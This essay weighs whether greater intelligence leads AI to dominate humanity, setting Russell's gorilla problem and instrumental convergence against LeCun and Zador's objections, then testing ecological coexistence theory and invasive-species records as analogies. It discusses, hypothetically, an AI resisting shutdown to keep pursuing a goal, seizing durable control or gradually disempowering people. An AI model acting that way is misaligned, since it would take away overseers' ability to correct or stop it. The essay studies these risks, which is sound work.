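# Does greater intelligence lead to dominance? The fear that AI will enslave humanity, and the case against it

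## The fear of machine rule and the objection to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines able to perceive, reason and act towards objectives. Many AI researchers expect the field to eventually produce superintelligence, an AI system better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fear that such a system would rule people is about as old as the field. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from this lecture in *If We Succeed* (2022). Critics answer that the fear misjudges how intelligence relates to power, because the cleverest people seldom run countries and being good at solving problems does not make anyone want to be in charge.

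Intelligence here means the ability to learn, predict and plan well enough to reach goals across many kinds of task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot book a train ticket has very little of it, and much less than a teenager who could learn to do both. People who fear machine rule and people who reject that fear define intelligence in nearly the same way, as skill at reaching goals, whatever those goals are. They disagree about what follows from having a lot of it.

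One critic, *Wired*'s founding editor Kevin Kelly, does reject the definition. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell agrees that no single scale exists, but he doesn't think this makes the weaker party any safer. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet this hasn't protected them from us.

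### The gorilla problem

Russell gave the fear its best-known form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage. Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reprints the passage. He worries that people who build superintelligent machines would put themselves in the gorillas' place.

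The argument for this fear has two premises. The first is that human intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, and the second is that humans will build systems more intelligent than themselves. It follows that humans will have to keep power, forever, over systems more powerful than they are. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) asked how people could keep power over such systems and answered that they obviously can't. He then turned to a question he found less bleak: what problem could people set a machine so that they would welcome the result, however well the machine solved it?

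The argument is strong partly because it assumes little about motive. Humans do not hate gorillas, and few want to rule them, but a ministry deciding where to put a road can settle a gorilla troop's future without considering the gorillas. Russell's account of how machines would come to do harm does not require malice either. People give a very capable system a fixed objective that leaves out something they care about, and the system pursues the objective anyway. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and on Russell's view an ordinary mistake in writing down the goal is enough to produce such a system.

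Some people who take the danger seriously have explained the limits of the comparison with apes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence does not always bring control. It is also not settled that intelligence best explains the control humans have, even if it includes their accumulated culture and technology. Carlsmith's more important point is that humans will steer much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He still thinks that if chimpanzees had been able to choose whether and how to create humans, they should have been careful.

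Depending on someone also does not necessarily lead to harm. Gorillas could do very well under humans who cared enough about them. Taken alone, the gorilla problem gives a reason to expect that people's prospects would depend on the machines' goals, but no indication of what those goals would be.

### Three outcomes under one word

People who voice the fear tend to use "enslave", "wipe out" and "take over" as if they meant the same thing. Critics do this too. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun go from machine "overlords" to the end of humanity within a sentence when describing the fear they reject.

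Enslavement in the literal sense means that machines would force people to work for them, as a farmer makes a horse pull a plough, and would have to keep them alive and obedient to do it. Extinction is different because it would leave nobody to command. In the third case, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but no longer decide anything that matters. The gorilla problem describes this loss of influence, since nobody puts gorillas to work. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) aptly calls it the gorillas' "marginalization".

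Humans could lose their influence to AI in two ways. In a takeover, one or more AI systems deliberately seize control. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as machines replace them in the economy, culture and government, without any machine seizing control. Either way, the result counts as loss of control once AI systems operate outside human control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) found both routes among experts who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. It groups extinction and permanent disempowerment under one doctrine. That is reasonable if the concern is that neither could be undone, but the two rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the other.

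Russell describes the slow route, imagining a race of "lotus eaters" who grow enfeebled as machines take over the running of civilisation. He credits the idea to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). In Russell's version, the machines might offer to stand back so that people keep their vigour, but people would find the exertion tiring and design machines that did more for them.

### Horns, elephants and the brilliant aide

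Zador and LeCun think the fear comes from confusing intelligence with the urge to dominate. The confusion is understandable, because humans descend from primates among whom intelligence helped an individual rise in the group and leave offspring. But they argue that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. It is a means of reaching goals, and the goals have to come from somewhere else. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which wired the instinct to survive into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

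Zador and LeCun cite other animals in support. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest, but give no figures for this. They do expect AI to cause harm, because armies will use it as a weapon and employers will use it to replace workers, and they regard the fear of machine rule as a distraction from both.

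The weak step in the objection is from "no natural selection" to "no unwanted goals". A machine does not inherit an animal's drives by descent, but it could acquire them in other ways. Russell argues that language models learn from text to imitate human behaviour, and that a system trained to imitate creatures with goals will probably acquire similar goals and pursue them for itself.

LeCun extended the argument in a later series of posts, reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He had no doubt that AI systems would eventually surpass humans in every domain that humans can handle. But he expected humans to remain the "apex species", which he defined as the species that sets the agenda, not necessarily the smartest one. He described the future machine as a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In another post, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Yann Thoughts*, he wrote that politicians,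 executives and generals often have advisers who are smarter than they are, and asked why anyone would feel threatened by leading smarter machines. Talking to James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he again compared future AI to staff, this time research assistants who may well be better than the scientists they work for, and said that "we will still be their boss".

The aide is a good example, but it mixes two explanations. A brilliant adviser may remain an adviser because she doesn't want the top job. Or she may want it but be unable to take it, because the leader has the office, the budget and the guards, and can dismiss her. LeCun relies on the first explanation, and for machines he supports it with a promise about engineering ("We will design AI to be like..."). Whether anyone can keep that promise is a separate question from whether intelligence leads to ambition.

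### Motive and capability

Much of the argument depends on what "dominance" means. It can mean a motive, wanting to control others, or a capability, being able to control them whether or not one wants to. A playground bully who loses every fight has only the motive, while a parent who carries a howling toddler out of a shop can control the child but usually has no drive to dominate. Zador and LeCun are writing about motive and the gorilla problem is about capability, so both could be right.

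The two senses are also distinct in animals, because an animal that fights for food may care only about the food. A commenter on the forum post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, remarked that dominant behaviour is often a means to an end, such as getting the best mates or the largest share of the food.

So the assumption that greater intelligence leads to dominance is really a bundle of four claims:

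1. Capability: a more intelligent party can win a contest with a less intelligent one.
2. Motive: it would want to.
3. Clash: its interests would conflict with those of the weaker party.
4. Durability: its victory would last.

In the claim about motive, "want" has to cover a calculated reason as well as an urge, or the claim would be too easy to refute. Durable control is command over resources, institutions or people's behaviour that lasts when others try to take it back. Suppose an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps with limited human direction, gets into a company's payment system. If an administrator locks it out an hour later, it had control only for that hour. Its control would be durable if the company could not lock it out without closing down.

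### Who denies what

LeCun only partly denies capability. He grants that machines will be smarter than people, but in the public argument that followed the 2019 article, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he questioned how much power this would give them. He argued that physics limits even the most intelligent machine and that its size and needs expose it to attack, just as a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He also argued that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador added that robots that attacked people would have to take retaliation into account. Russell comes close to making capability true by definition. If intelligence is skill at achieving objectives, and power is the ability to achieve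 them regardless of what others want, then intelligence leads almost directly to power. This may leave too much out, because getting one's way against resistance also takes money, weapons, allies and time.

Most critics question whether AI would have a motive to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes, says that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The science writer Michael Shermer similarly argues that computers lack the emotions humans have. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) counters Shermer with the example of a heat-seeking missile, which is dangerous without feeling aggression. Russell accepts that machines would have no built-in lust for power but denies that this removes the danger. A robot that cares only about fetching coffee still has a reason to stop anyone from switching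 it off. This is a special case of what researchers call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. LeCun replied that such derived aims drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI and humans would come into conflict. LeCun expects no conflict worth fearing, because AI would not be built to fight humans for the same resources and would live in symbiosis with them. He argues that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, as a carmaker would be to leave out the brakes. Critics writing in the magazine *Noema* are similarly optimistic because, in ecology, a superior competitor often leaves room for weaker ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts the danger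 for a different reason. He thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the machine might understand this and have no reason to mind. He answered LeCun by saying that people already put wrong objectives into powerful systems. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, and Russell asked why it had needed to stop. Elsewhere, Russell rules out coexistence in human-machine teams unless the machines share human goals.

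During the debate, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, said he thought the disagreement depended on whether people can handle misaligned objectives. He was not sure whether they can. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell might not, given the stakes. That seems a fair reading of their positions, and it means the quarrel is less about the nature of intelligence than either side's slogans imply.

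The claim that machine rule would last gets the least argument, although Russell's word "forever" depends on it. LeCun argues against it that people can keep changing a machine's objectives after building it, and that a robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. Many AI researchers make the simpler argument that one can always pull the plug. Russell answers that a superintelligent system would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. Forecasters who expect a lasting victory often appeal to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others combined.

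### What each outcome requires

The outcomes do not all depend on the same claims, so a critic who refutes one claim has not necessarily answered the whole fear.

| Claim | Forced service | Extinction | Takeover, with people alive | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No contest takes place |
| Motive | Yes, to control people in particular | A reason to act; no wish to rule | Yes, as an urge or as a means | No |
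| Clash | Yes | Yes, though indifference may do | Yes | Not for the loss itself |
| Durability | Yes, day after day | One success is final | Yes | Yes |

Forced service is the most familiar version of the fear and also the weakest, because it requires the most assumptions. It depends on all four claims and on another that its believers rarely state, that human labour would be worth more to the machines than the resources needed to guard the labourers. A system better than people at nearly every cognitive task would have little use for human thinking, and would need human manual labour only while robots were scarce or inadequate.

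AI could cause human extinction without any drive to dominate, just as a developer can kill the frogs in a marsh by draining it without wanting to govern them. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* lists the conditions that would all have to hold for disaster, and ambition is not among them. The system would have to be at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, have a goal at odds with what almost everyone wants, and resist correction and shutdown. To rule out this outcome, a critic has to argue that AI won't be that capable, that its goals won't conflict with ours, or that it would have no sufficient reason to act. Zador and LeCun's point about horns does none of these.

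Their objection applies least to gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions and later find they cannot take them back. This can happen without a contest between humans and AI, or any wish by AI to win one. It could happen even with LeCun's loyal aide. A leader who signs whatever the aide puts on the desk keeps the title and the power to dismiss her, but after enough years may be unable to do the work without her. By LeCun's own test, the apex species is the one that sets the agenda, and it would be hard to say whether the leader or the aide is setting it.

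## When ecological theory lets a weaker competitor survive

For about a century, ecologists have studied a question much like the one about AI: what happens to a species when a better competitor moves in. The original species often survives in smaller numbers, as long as the two do not live on quite the same things. Some critics of the fear of AI rely on this finding, so it matters how widely it applies.

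### A web with no top

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers from Montreal and Google used ecology to argue against the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Apart from humans, they know of no species that has done so. Their example of the reverse comes from the Late Devonian, around 370 million years ago, when plants diversified quickly and changed the atmosphere. This is one suspected cause of a mass extinction that removed three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

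They also argue that nature is a web of species that depend on one another, not a ladder, and that biologists usually use "dominance" to mean a relation between members of the same species. In their view, one species wipes out another in one of three ways: by competing for the same resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or surroundings it needs.

They argue that none of these fits AI "as it stands". Humans do not compete with AI for energy, chips and networks, because humans supply them. AI cannot physically hunt anyone. It could kill large numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but they think giving such weapons to any autonomous system would be alarming, superintelligent or not. As for the environment, they say AI emits far less carbon than construction and transport, and that people decide whether to build more data centres.

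Their positive argument is that AI needs people to mine its metals and run its power stations, much as people need plants to make oxygen. A superintelligent system would presumably notice this and try to keep humanity going, so they expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides. They add that if mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation, data-centre construction, cable-laying and logistics all ran without people, a superintelligent system might decide that humans were superfluous and kill them. In 2023 they thought such an economy unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software.

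They accept that a superior competitor can be deadly, but claim that the present arrangement between people and AI lacks the features that make it so. The Devonian example is also less comforting than it looks, because the plants killed animals with which they had no conflict.

### Complete competitors

The basic result in this part of ecology is competitive exclusion, which means that when two competitors depend on the same limiting resource, one disappears. A resource is limiting when a shortage of it holds a population down, as a shortage of nest holes may do for woodpeckers. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Hardin (1960) summarized the result as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant that if two species that don't interbreed live in the same place in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will eventually die out.

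Hardin used an imaginary bank to explain why even a slightly weaker competitor eventually disappears. The bank pays one depositor 2% compound interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, it takes away one million, from each in proportion to what they hold. The depositor earning 2.01% eventually has all the money, but if the two start with equal savings, reaching 99% takes about 47,000 years.

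Many ecologists credit the principle to Georgii Gause, a Russian biologist who grew species of single-celled *Paramecium* together in the 1930s. Hardin thought this was a mistake, since Gause drew no general conclusion from his experiments and acknowledged that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had worked out the theory before him. The same *Paramecium* species won every time, according to the University of Michigan's *Competition and Resource Scarcity*. Hardin reports that when Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together, in experiments spanning more than a decade, one always eliminated the other, but the winner varied even when Park held conditions as steady as he could.

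In lakes, dozens of species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in open water, may share the same water, though by Hardin's principle only one should be left. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many can coexist. The water is well mixed, so it offers few separate places to live. Most of the species need light and much the same minerals, and in summer those minerals run so low that competition should be severe.

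Hutchinson's main answer was that exclusion takes time. If the season changes before one alga has finished displacing another, the advantage may pass to a third. He expected exclusion to finish in fast-breeding bacteria under steady conditions, and in long-lived animals such as birds, which have to cope with every season, but not in organisms whose generations last days or weeks. But he noted that if changing conditions were the whole explanation, species should keep dying out by chance, yet sediments show the same algae living side by side for centuries. So he added other possibilities, including predators that keep one competitor's numbers down and algae that live on vitamins made by their rivals.

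Some ecologists distrusted the principle altogether. A few months after Hardin's article, Lamont Cole warned in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960) that a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (1976), Armstrong and McGehee built a model where any number of species can coexist on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs of exclusion all relied on the very restrictive assumption that each species' growth rate rises in a straight line with its resources.

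Hardin held that no experiment could refute the principle. If two species go on living together, its defenders conclude that they have missed some difference between the species and look for it. The principle is therefore a good reason to ask what keeps a weaker competitor alive, but a poor basis for predicting that any particular one is doomed.

### Working out who survives

The Lotka-Volterra competition equations turn that question into arithmetic. Suppose species 1 is the stronger. N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species. K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the numbers that the place can support of each species living alone. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ apply when both species are scarce. The competition coefficient a₂₁ is the effect of one individual of species 1 on species 2, compared with the effect of one more member of species 2, and a₁₂ is the same thing in the other direction.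 The two populations then grow or shrink at these rates:

Species 1: r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂) / K₁)

Species 2: r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁) / K₂)

To find out whether species 2 survives, imagine that it has almost gone. Species 1 has the place to itself and stands at K₁, and N₂ is close to zero. The bracket for species 2 becomes 1 − a₂₁K₁/K₂. If this is positive, the last few members of species 2 multiply and the species recovers. If it is negative, they dwindle to nothing. Species 2 therefore survives when

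K₂ > a₂₁K₁

Species 2 can last only if the place can support more of them than a full population of species 1 would displace. Neither species' growth rate appears in this condition, so in this model breeding faster brings a species to its final number sooner but doesn't decide whether the weaker one lasts.

Now let K₁ be 1,000, K₂ be 100 and both coefficients be 0.05, so that twenty individuals of species 1 use up as much of species 2's living as one member of species 2 does. A full population of species 1 takes 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 from a capacity of 100, and species 2 survives. Setting both rates of change to zero gives its final number:

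N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁) / (1 − a₁₂a₂₁) = 50 / 0.9975, or about 50

Species 2 persists at half its former number. If both coefficients are 0.12 instead, species 1 uses resources that would support 120 members of species 2. The environment can support only 100, so species 2 dies out. The threshold for extinction is 0.1, so species 2 can go from half its former number to extinction with a fairly small increase in how much the two species depend on the same resources.

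In the equations, arriving first can also decide which species survives, but it gives the weaker species little protection. If each species harms the other more than it harms itself, neither can invade, and whichever arrived first keeps the place. Humans were here first, but for this to happen with these capacities, each member of the weaker species would have to harm species 1 more than ten times as much as a member of species 1 does.

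### How large an advantage the weaker side can survive

Chesson (2013), in *Species Competition and Predation*, gives the condition in a more general form. A species' niche is the set of resources and conditions it lives on and its effect on them. Niche overlap, written ρ, is how far two competitors depend on the same limiting resources, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). Chesson also counts shared predators, since two species that feed the same predator can harm each other without eating any of the same food. Average fitness, written κ, is how well a species meets its energy needs and avoids predators while all the competitors are scarce. Two species can coexist when

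ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

The less the niches of two competing species overlap, the larger the fitness gap the weaker one can survive. If their niches overlap completely, any advantage lets the stronger species exclude the weaker, which is Hardin's principle. If the overlap is one half, the stronger species has to be more than twice as fit to exclude the other. If there is no overlap, it can't exclude the other, however large its advantage.

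In the worked example, the two coefficients are equal, so ρ equals their shared value and the fitness ratio is K₁/K₂ = 10.

| Niche overlap | Largest fitness advantage the weaker species can survive | Weaker species settles at (alone: 100) | Stronger species settles at (alone: 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 times | 90 | 999 |
| 0.05 | 20 times | 50 | 997 |
| 0.09 | 11 times | 10 | 999 |
| 0.12 | 8 times | 0 | 1,000 |

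Intelligence is not part of the condition. When several species compete for a single resource, the one that can survive on the least of it usually wins, and a mould may do that better than a mammal. Richards and colleagues are right on this point, and the step from "more intelligent" to "fitter" needs a separate argument. For AI, the argument would be that intelligence helps a system get more out of the resources it has, which would raise its fitness, or reach resources it could not use before, which could widen the overlap.

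Chesson separates two kinds of mechanism that help a weaker species survive. Stabilising mechanisms reduce the overlap between species, for instance when each specialises in a different food. Equalising mechanisms reduce the gap in fitness. The abstract of *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) explains that diversity slowly decays without some stabilising mechanism, so equalising alone is not enough. In policy, training people to keep pace with AI would be an equalising measure, and on this theory it would mostly delay their displacement. Reserving some land, electricity or kinds of work for people would be a stabilising one. A predator that feeds mainly on the stronger species also narrows the fitness gap, and a regulator that restricts the largest AI companies most might do something similar. But Chesson finds that such a predator cannot stabilise coexistence by itself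 if its pressure stays the same however common its prey becomes.

He also warns that the Lotka-Volterra equations illustrate general principles and cannot give precise outcomes for any particular system. This limit applies even more to people and machines. The theory also doesn't imply that coexistence is the normal result. *Functional traits and phenotypic plasticity modulate species coexistence across contrasting climatic conditions* used data from an experiment on competing plants to compute the outcome for 1,012 combinations of 3 to 20 species, and found that few could coexist. Coexistence is harder with many competitors partly because their effects add up. If two stronger species each take 50 from a capacity of 100, they leave nothing for a weaker one, unless they also reduce each other's numbers. People might therefore be able to live alongside any one kind of AI system but not all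 of them together.

### Alive but not in charge

The theory supports the critics on one point, that a competitor's superiority does not by itself imply the extinction of others. It can be ten or a hundred times as fit as they are and still leave room for them. A world with many niches can hold many weaker competitors.

But a species can survive with almost no influence over its competitor. At an overlap of 0.05, the weaker species loses half its number and the stronger loses about a quarter of one percent. Every further hundred individuals of the stronger species would reduce the weaker by another five, out of fifty. If the weaker species doubled its carrying capacity, the stronger species' numbers would barely fall. Ecologists would call this coexistence, although *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* describes a field split into schools that define the word differently.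 Chesson's definition requires each species to recover after a fall to low numbers, but it doesn't require that either can influence what the other does.

Gorillas coexist with humans in this sense, but humans control their future, even in a well-run reserve. Russell's gorilla problem is about this loss of control. So even if the ecological argument succeeded completely, it would answer the fear of extinction but not the fear of losing control to AI.

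### What people and machines might both need

Energy is the clearest case of overlap. Richards and colleagues say that AI doesn't compete with humans for energy, because humans provide it. But the people who provide it may not be the people who go short. A company buying electricity for a data centre bids against every household on the same grid, and if supply is tight, households pay more. AI prompts this competition between people, but no machine has to decide anything. In the theory, what matters is whether energy is limiting, not how much of it AI uses, and a country that builds power stations fast enough could keep it from becoming limiting.

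Human and machine needs for land and materials overlap less, at least for now. A solar farm can replace a wheat field, and data centres and hospitals both need copper. But machines don't need many of the things that keep people alive, such as wheat, and they can work in deserts or in orbit, where few people want to live.

The overlap may be largest in paid work. Many people have little to sell except their labour, so wages are their limiting resource, and a superintelligent system could do almost any office job. Hardin saw in 1960 that his principle applied to economic competition. Firms that fear losing form cartels or sell a slightly different product, workers form unions and press for minimum wages, and societies pass laws against monopolies. Hardin regarded these as ways to stop competition from reaching its natural end. Unlike flour beetles, people can change the terms of the contest,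 but only while they have enough political influence. Someone who has lost a job to a machine can also live on savings or a pension that the machine did not compete for.

### A competitor that redesigns itself

In nature, a superior competitor usually leaves room for weaker ones, since being good at one thing makes an animal worse at another. Chesson gives this as a reason why specialists persist, because traits that suit one kind of food tend to suit another badly. A heavy beak, for example, cracks hard seeds but is clumsy with small insects. The stronger species can overcome this limit only by evolving, which usually takes many generations, and its competitors evolve during that time too.

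AI developers face a weaker version of the same limit. They can copy a system, train one copy for law and another for warehouse robots, and keep both, so the collection can cover many niches even though each copy may be specialised. A chip running the legal copy cannot run the robot copy at the same moment, so some trade-off remains, but building more chips eases it. If AI systems took over the redesigning, they could enter new niches as fast as hardware allowed. The coefficients in the equations, which a textbook treats as fixed, would then depend partly on the stronger competitor's decisions.

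It could also do harm without entering any new niche. Suppose the overlap stays at 0.05 but the stronger species improves until its carrying capacity is 2,000 instead of 1,000. It now takes 5% of 2,000, or 100, which is the weaker species' entire capacity. So a small overlap protects people only against a competitor that stays roughly the same size. An experiment with microbes gives this some support. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* paired strains of baker's yeast with strains of a bacterium and measured how quickly the weaker partner could recover from low numbers. The difference in fitness accounted for 48% of the variation in recovery, and the difference in niche for less than 9%. These percentages come from two microbes in a laboratory and shouldn't be applied to an economy, but they suggest that a competitor getting better at what it already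 does can matter more than one entering a new niche.

A system that can redesign itself to enter new niches can also leave crowded ones. If it could collect solar power in space, it might have less reason to fight over the supply on Earth. Greater capability makes it easier both to take resources from others and to find them elsewhere, and the theory doesn't predict which will become easier faster. Farming and clothing let people live in almost every habitat on land without waiting for their bodies to change, but people also kept using their old habitats.

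### Harm without rivalry

One reply to the *Noema* essay argues that a more intelligent species can ruin another without malice, as a side effect of wanting something else. Its main example is the rhinoceros, which poachers drove to the brink of extinction because some people wanted the horns. But poaching is a form of hunting, one of the three routes that Richards and colleagues list. The cane toad, which the reply mentions only as a species that upset a natural balance, shows that one species can harm another without hunting it or competing with it. Where people have introduced the toad, its poisonous skin kills predators that try to eat it, whether or not they share its food.

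According to the reply, AI will probably come to compete with people for resources, even if it does not now. An advanced system might leave no room for human civilisation by covering all the land with solar panels, or by re-engineering the environment on a huge scale with no regard for the consequences. Taking the land would be ordinary competition, but spoiling the climate as a by-product would be closer to the toad's case, since the system could do that without needing anything that people use. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, such a by-product would lower K₂, the number of the weaker species that the place can support. If K₂ falls from 100 to 40 while the overlap stays at 0.05, the weaker species dies out. If K₂ falls to zero, it dies out even with no overlap.

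This falls under the third route in the *Noema* essay, changing the surroundings. Richards and colleagues discuss it only as a question of carbon emissions that people control. That is fair for AI as it stood in 2023, but it doesn't cover a system that makes its own decisions about land or industry. Their argument from separate needs is awkward for such a system, because low overlap removes a shared interest as well as a reason for conflict. Two species that drink from the same river both suffer if it is polluted. A machine that doesn't breathe has no need to fight people for air, but it also has no need of its own to keep the air breathable.

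### When one side stops needing the other

Dependence is the best part of the *Noema* argument. Hutchinson described a case among plankton, where some algae need vitamins they cannot make. If a more efficient alga needs a vitamin that a less efficient one produces in excess, the two can coexist for good, because the more efficient alga would run short of the vitamin if it displaced the other.

In the equations, mutualism changes one species' effect on the other from negative to positive. If each individual of species 1 adds 0.05 to the number of species 2 that the environment can support, species 2 settles near 150, above the 100 it would reach alone. If the benefit stops, species 2 returns to 100 at best. If each individual of species 1 instead subtracts 0.12, species 2, the weaker competitor, dies out, however useful it was before. Similarly, if the efficient alga became able to make its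 own vitamin, it would no longer benefit from its neighbour, and the two would be ordinary competitors.

Like the less efficient alga, people are protected as long as AI cannot maintain its own hardware. That protection would end once the supply-chain condition in the *Noema* essay was met, but it could weaken well before then. A company can automate its mines to save on wages without considering the balance between humans and AI, and each such step leaves AI dependent on fewer people's work. Richards and colleagues expect people to use these steps as chances to intervene. The reply to their essay points out that governments may instead have reason to hurry, because a country that gives AI more authority over its infrastructure could gain an economic or military advantage over its rivals. People may also become more dependent on AI during the same years, if they hand over work and forget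 how to do it.

Dependence offers limited protection even while it lasts. Humans need plants for oxygen and food, so they have good reason to keep some plants alive, but not any particular ones. They still clear forests and plant the crops they prefer. Similarly, an AI system that depended on human labour would need only enough people to run the mines and chip factories, which is far fewer than everyone. It would have a reason to keep those workers alive but not necessarily to leave them free, and it would have a motive for forced labour that a self-sufficient machine would lack.

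## What superior competitors and humans have done to other species

Theory gives the conditions under which a weaker competitor survives, but not how often real species meet them. Much of the best evidence on that comes from species that people have moved. Since about 1500, ships and later aircraft have carried plants and animals to places they could not have reached on their own, and biologists can check which native species are still there.

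### Rivals and predators

Bellard, Cassey and Blackburn (2016), in *Alien species as a driver of recent extinctions*, used the Red List, a global register of threatened and extinct species, to identify what caused the extinctions of plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals since 1500. Introduced species were the second most common cause. The university's summary, *Alien plants and animals drive native species to extinction* (2016), lists overexploitation, such as hunting and fishing, as the most common, but introduced species led among amphibians, reptiles and mammals. A later count in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* ranks introduced species first overall, as one listed cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions.

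These totals combine cats, goats, diseases and weeds, only some of which are competitors. For birds, *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* separates the mechanisms. Introduced species contributed to the loss of 82 species and 70 subspecies. Predation affected 117 of these, habitat damage 31, disease 29 and competition only 6. Some birds were affected in more than one way.

In *Biotic Globalization*, Davis (2003) concluded that competition from newcomers is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, worldwide or within most local communities. He thought habitat loss and interactions between levels of the food chain, such as predation, mattered more. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines then analysed all documented vertebrate extinctions linked to introduced species and found that predators such as foxes, cats and rats accounted for four fifths of them. The New York Times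 (2008) quoted Sax's explanation: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives."

Sax and Gaines also compared plants and birds on islands. In New Zealand, about 2,000 foreign plant species now grow wild beside a similar number of natives, and only three native species have died out. But many islands have lost about as many bird species as they have gained, largely because rats and cats arrived as well as new birds.

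A competitor takes over where it has the advantage, and the native species survives where it doesn't, perhaps on thin soil or a shaded bank. In terms of the coexistence condition, their niches overlap only partly. A predator, however, can follow its prey into those places, and it can keep killing a species that has become too rare to feed it, as long as it has something else to eat. Cats in Australia, for example, can live on rabbits while they kill the last of a scarce marsupial species.

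*Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* questions whether foxes and cats caused Australia's mammal losses. An earlier meta-analysis had found that introduced predators harm their prey more than native ones do, but the review calls this conclusion premature because the difference came from four Australian baiting studies that had no data on predators. According to the review, the most compelling evidence against foxes and cats is that extinctions are concentrated among mammals of the size they hunt, in dry country where the two predators can be more common.

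These findings only partly support the critics' case about AI. A system that did some jobs better than people would resemble the foreign weed, and people would probably still make a living somewhere, though it might be a poor one. A system that covered farmland with solar panels would be closer to habitat loss, which Davis considers a greater threat than competition. Native plants' success against foreign ones is weak evidence of how people would fare in that case.

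### Extinctions still to come

The record may also understate the harm competition does, because it is short. Ecologists use the term extinction debt for future extinctions that present conditions have already made inevitable. *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013) combined field measurements with a mathematical model to look for such a debt in California, where European grasses have taken over much of the grassland. The native plants survive in patches that don't suit the grasses. As the grasses spread, these patches shrink and produce fewer seeds, so the plants in any one patch are more likely to die out. Seeds are also less likely to reach another patch and start again there. Even where extinction is certain in the model, it may take hundreds of years.

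Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, accept that nobody has shown that any native plant went extinct solely or directly because of foreign plants. They think biologists have focused too much on extinction itself. They describe six thresholds on the way to it, starting when a population loses individuals faster than it replaces them and ending when the last plant and the last seed are gone. Foreign plants have pushed many native species past the early thresholds. On land in New Zealand invaded by a foreign climbing vine, 24% of the native plant species disappeared within 26 years, including 37% of the herbaceous ones. No tall trees disappeared, but a tree can stand for a century in a place where its seedlings no longer survive. Some seeds can also lie in the soil for more than 400 years, which makes it hard to say when a plant species is extinct.

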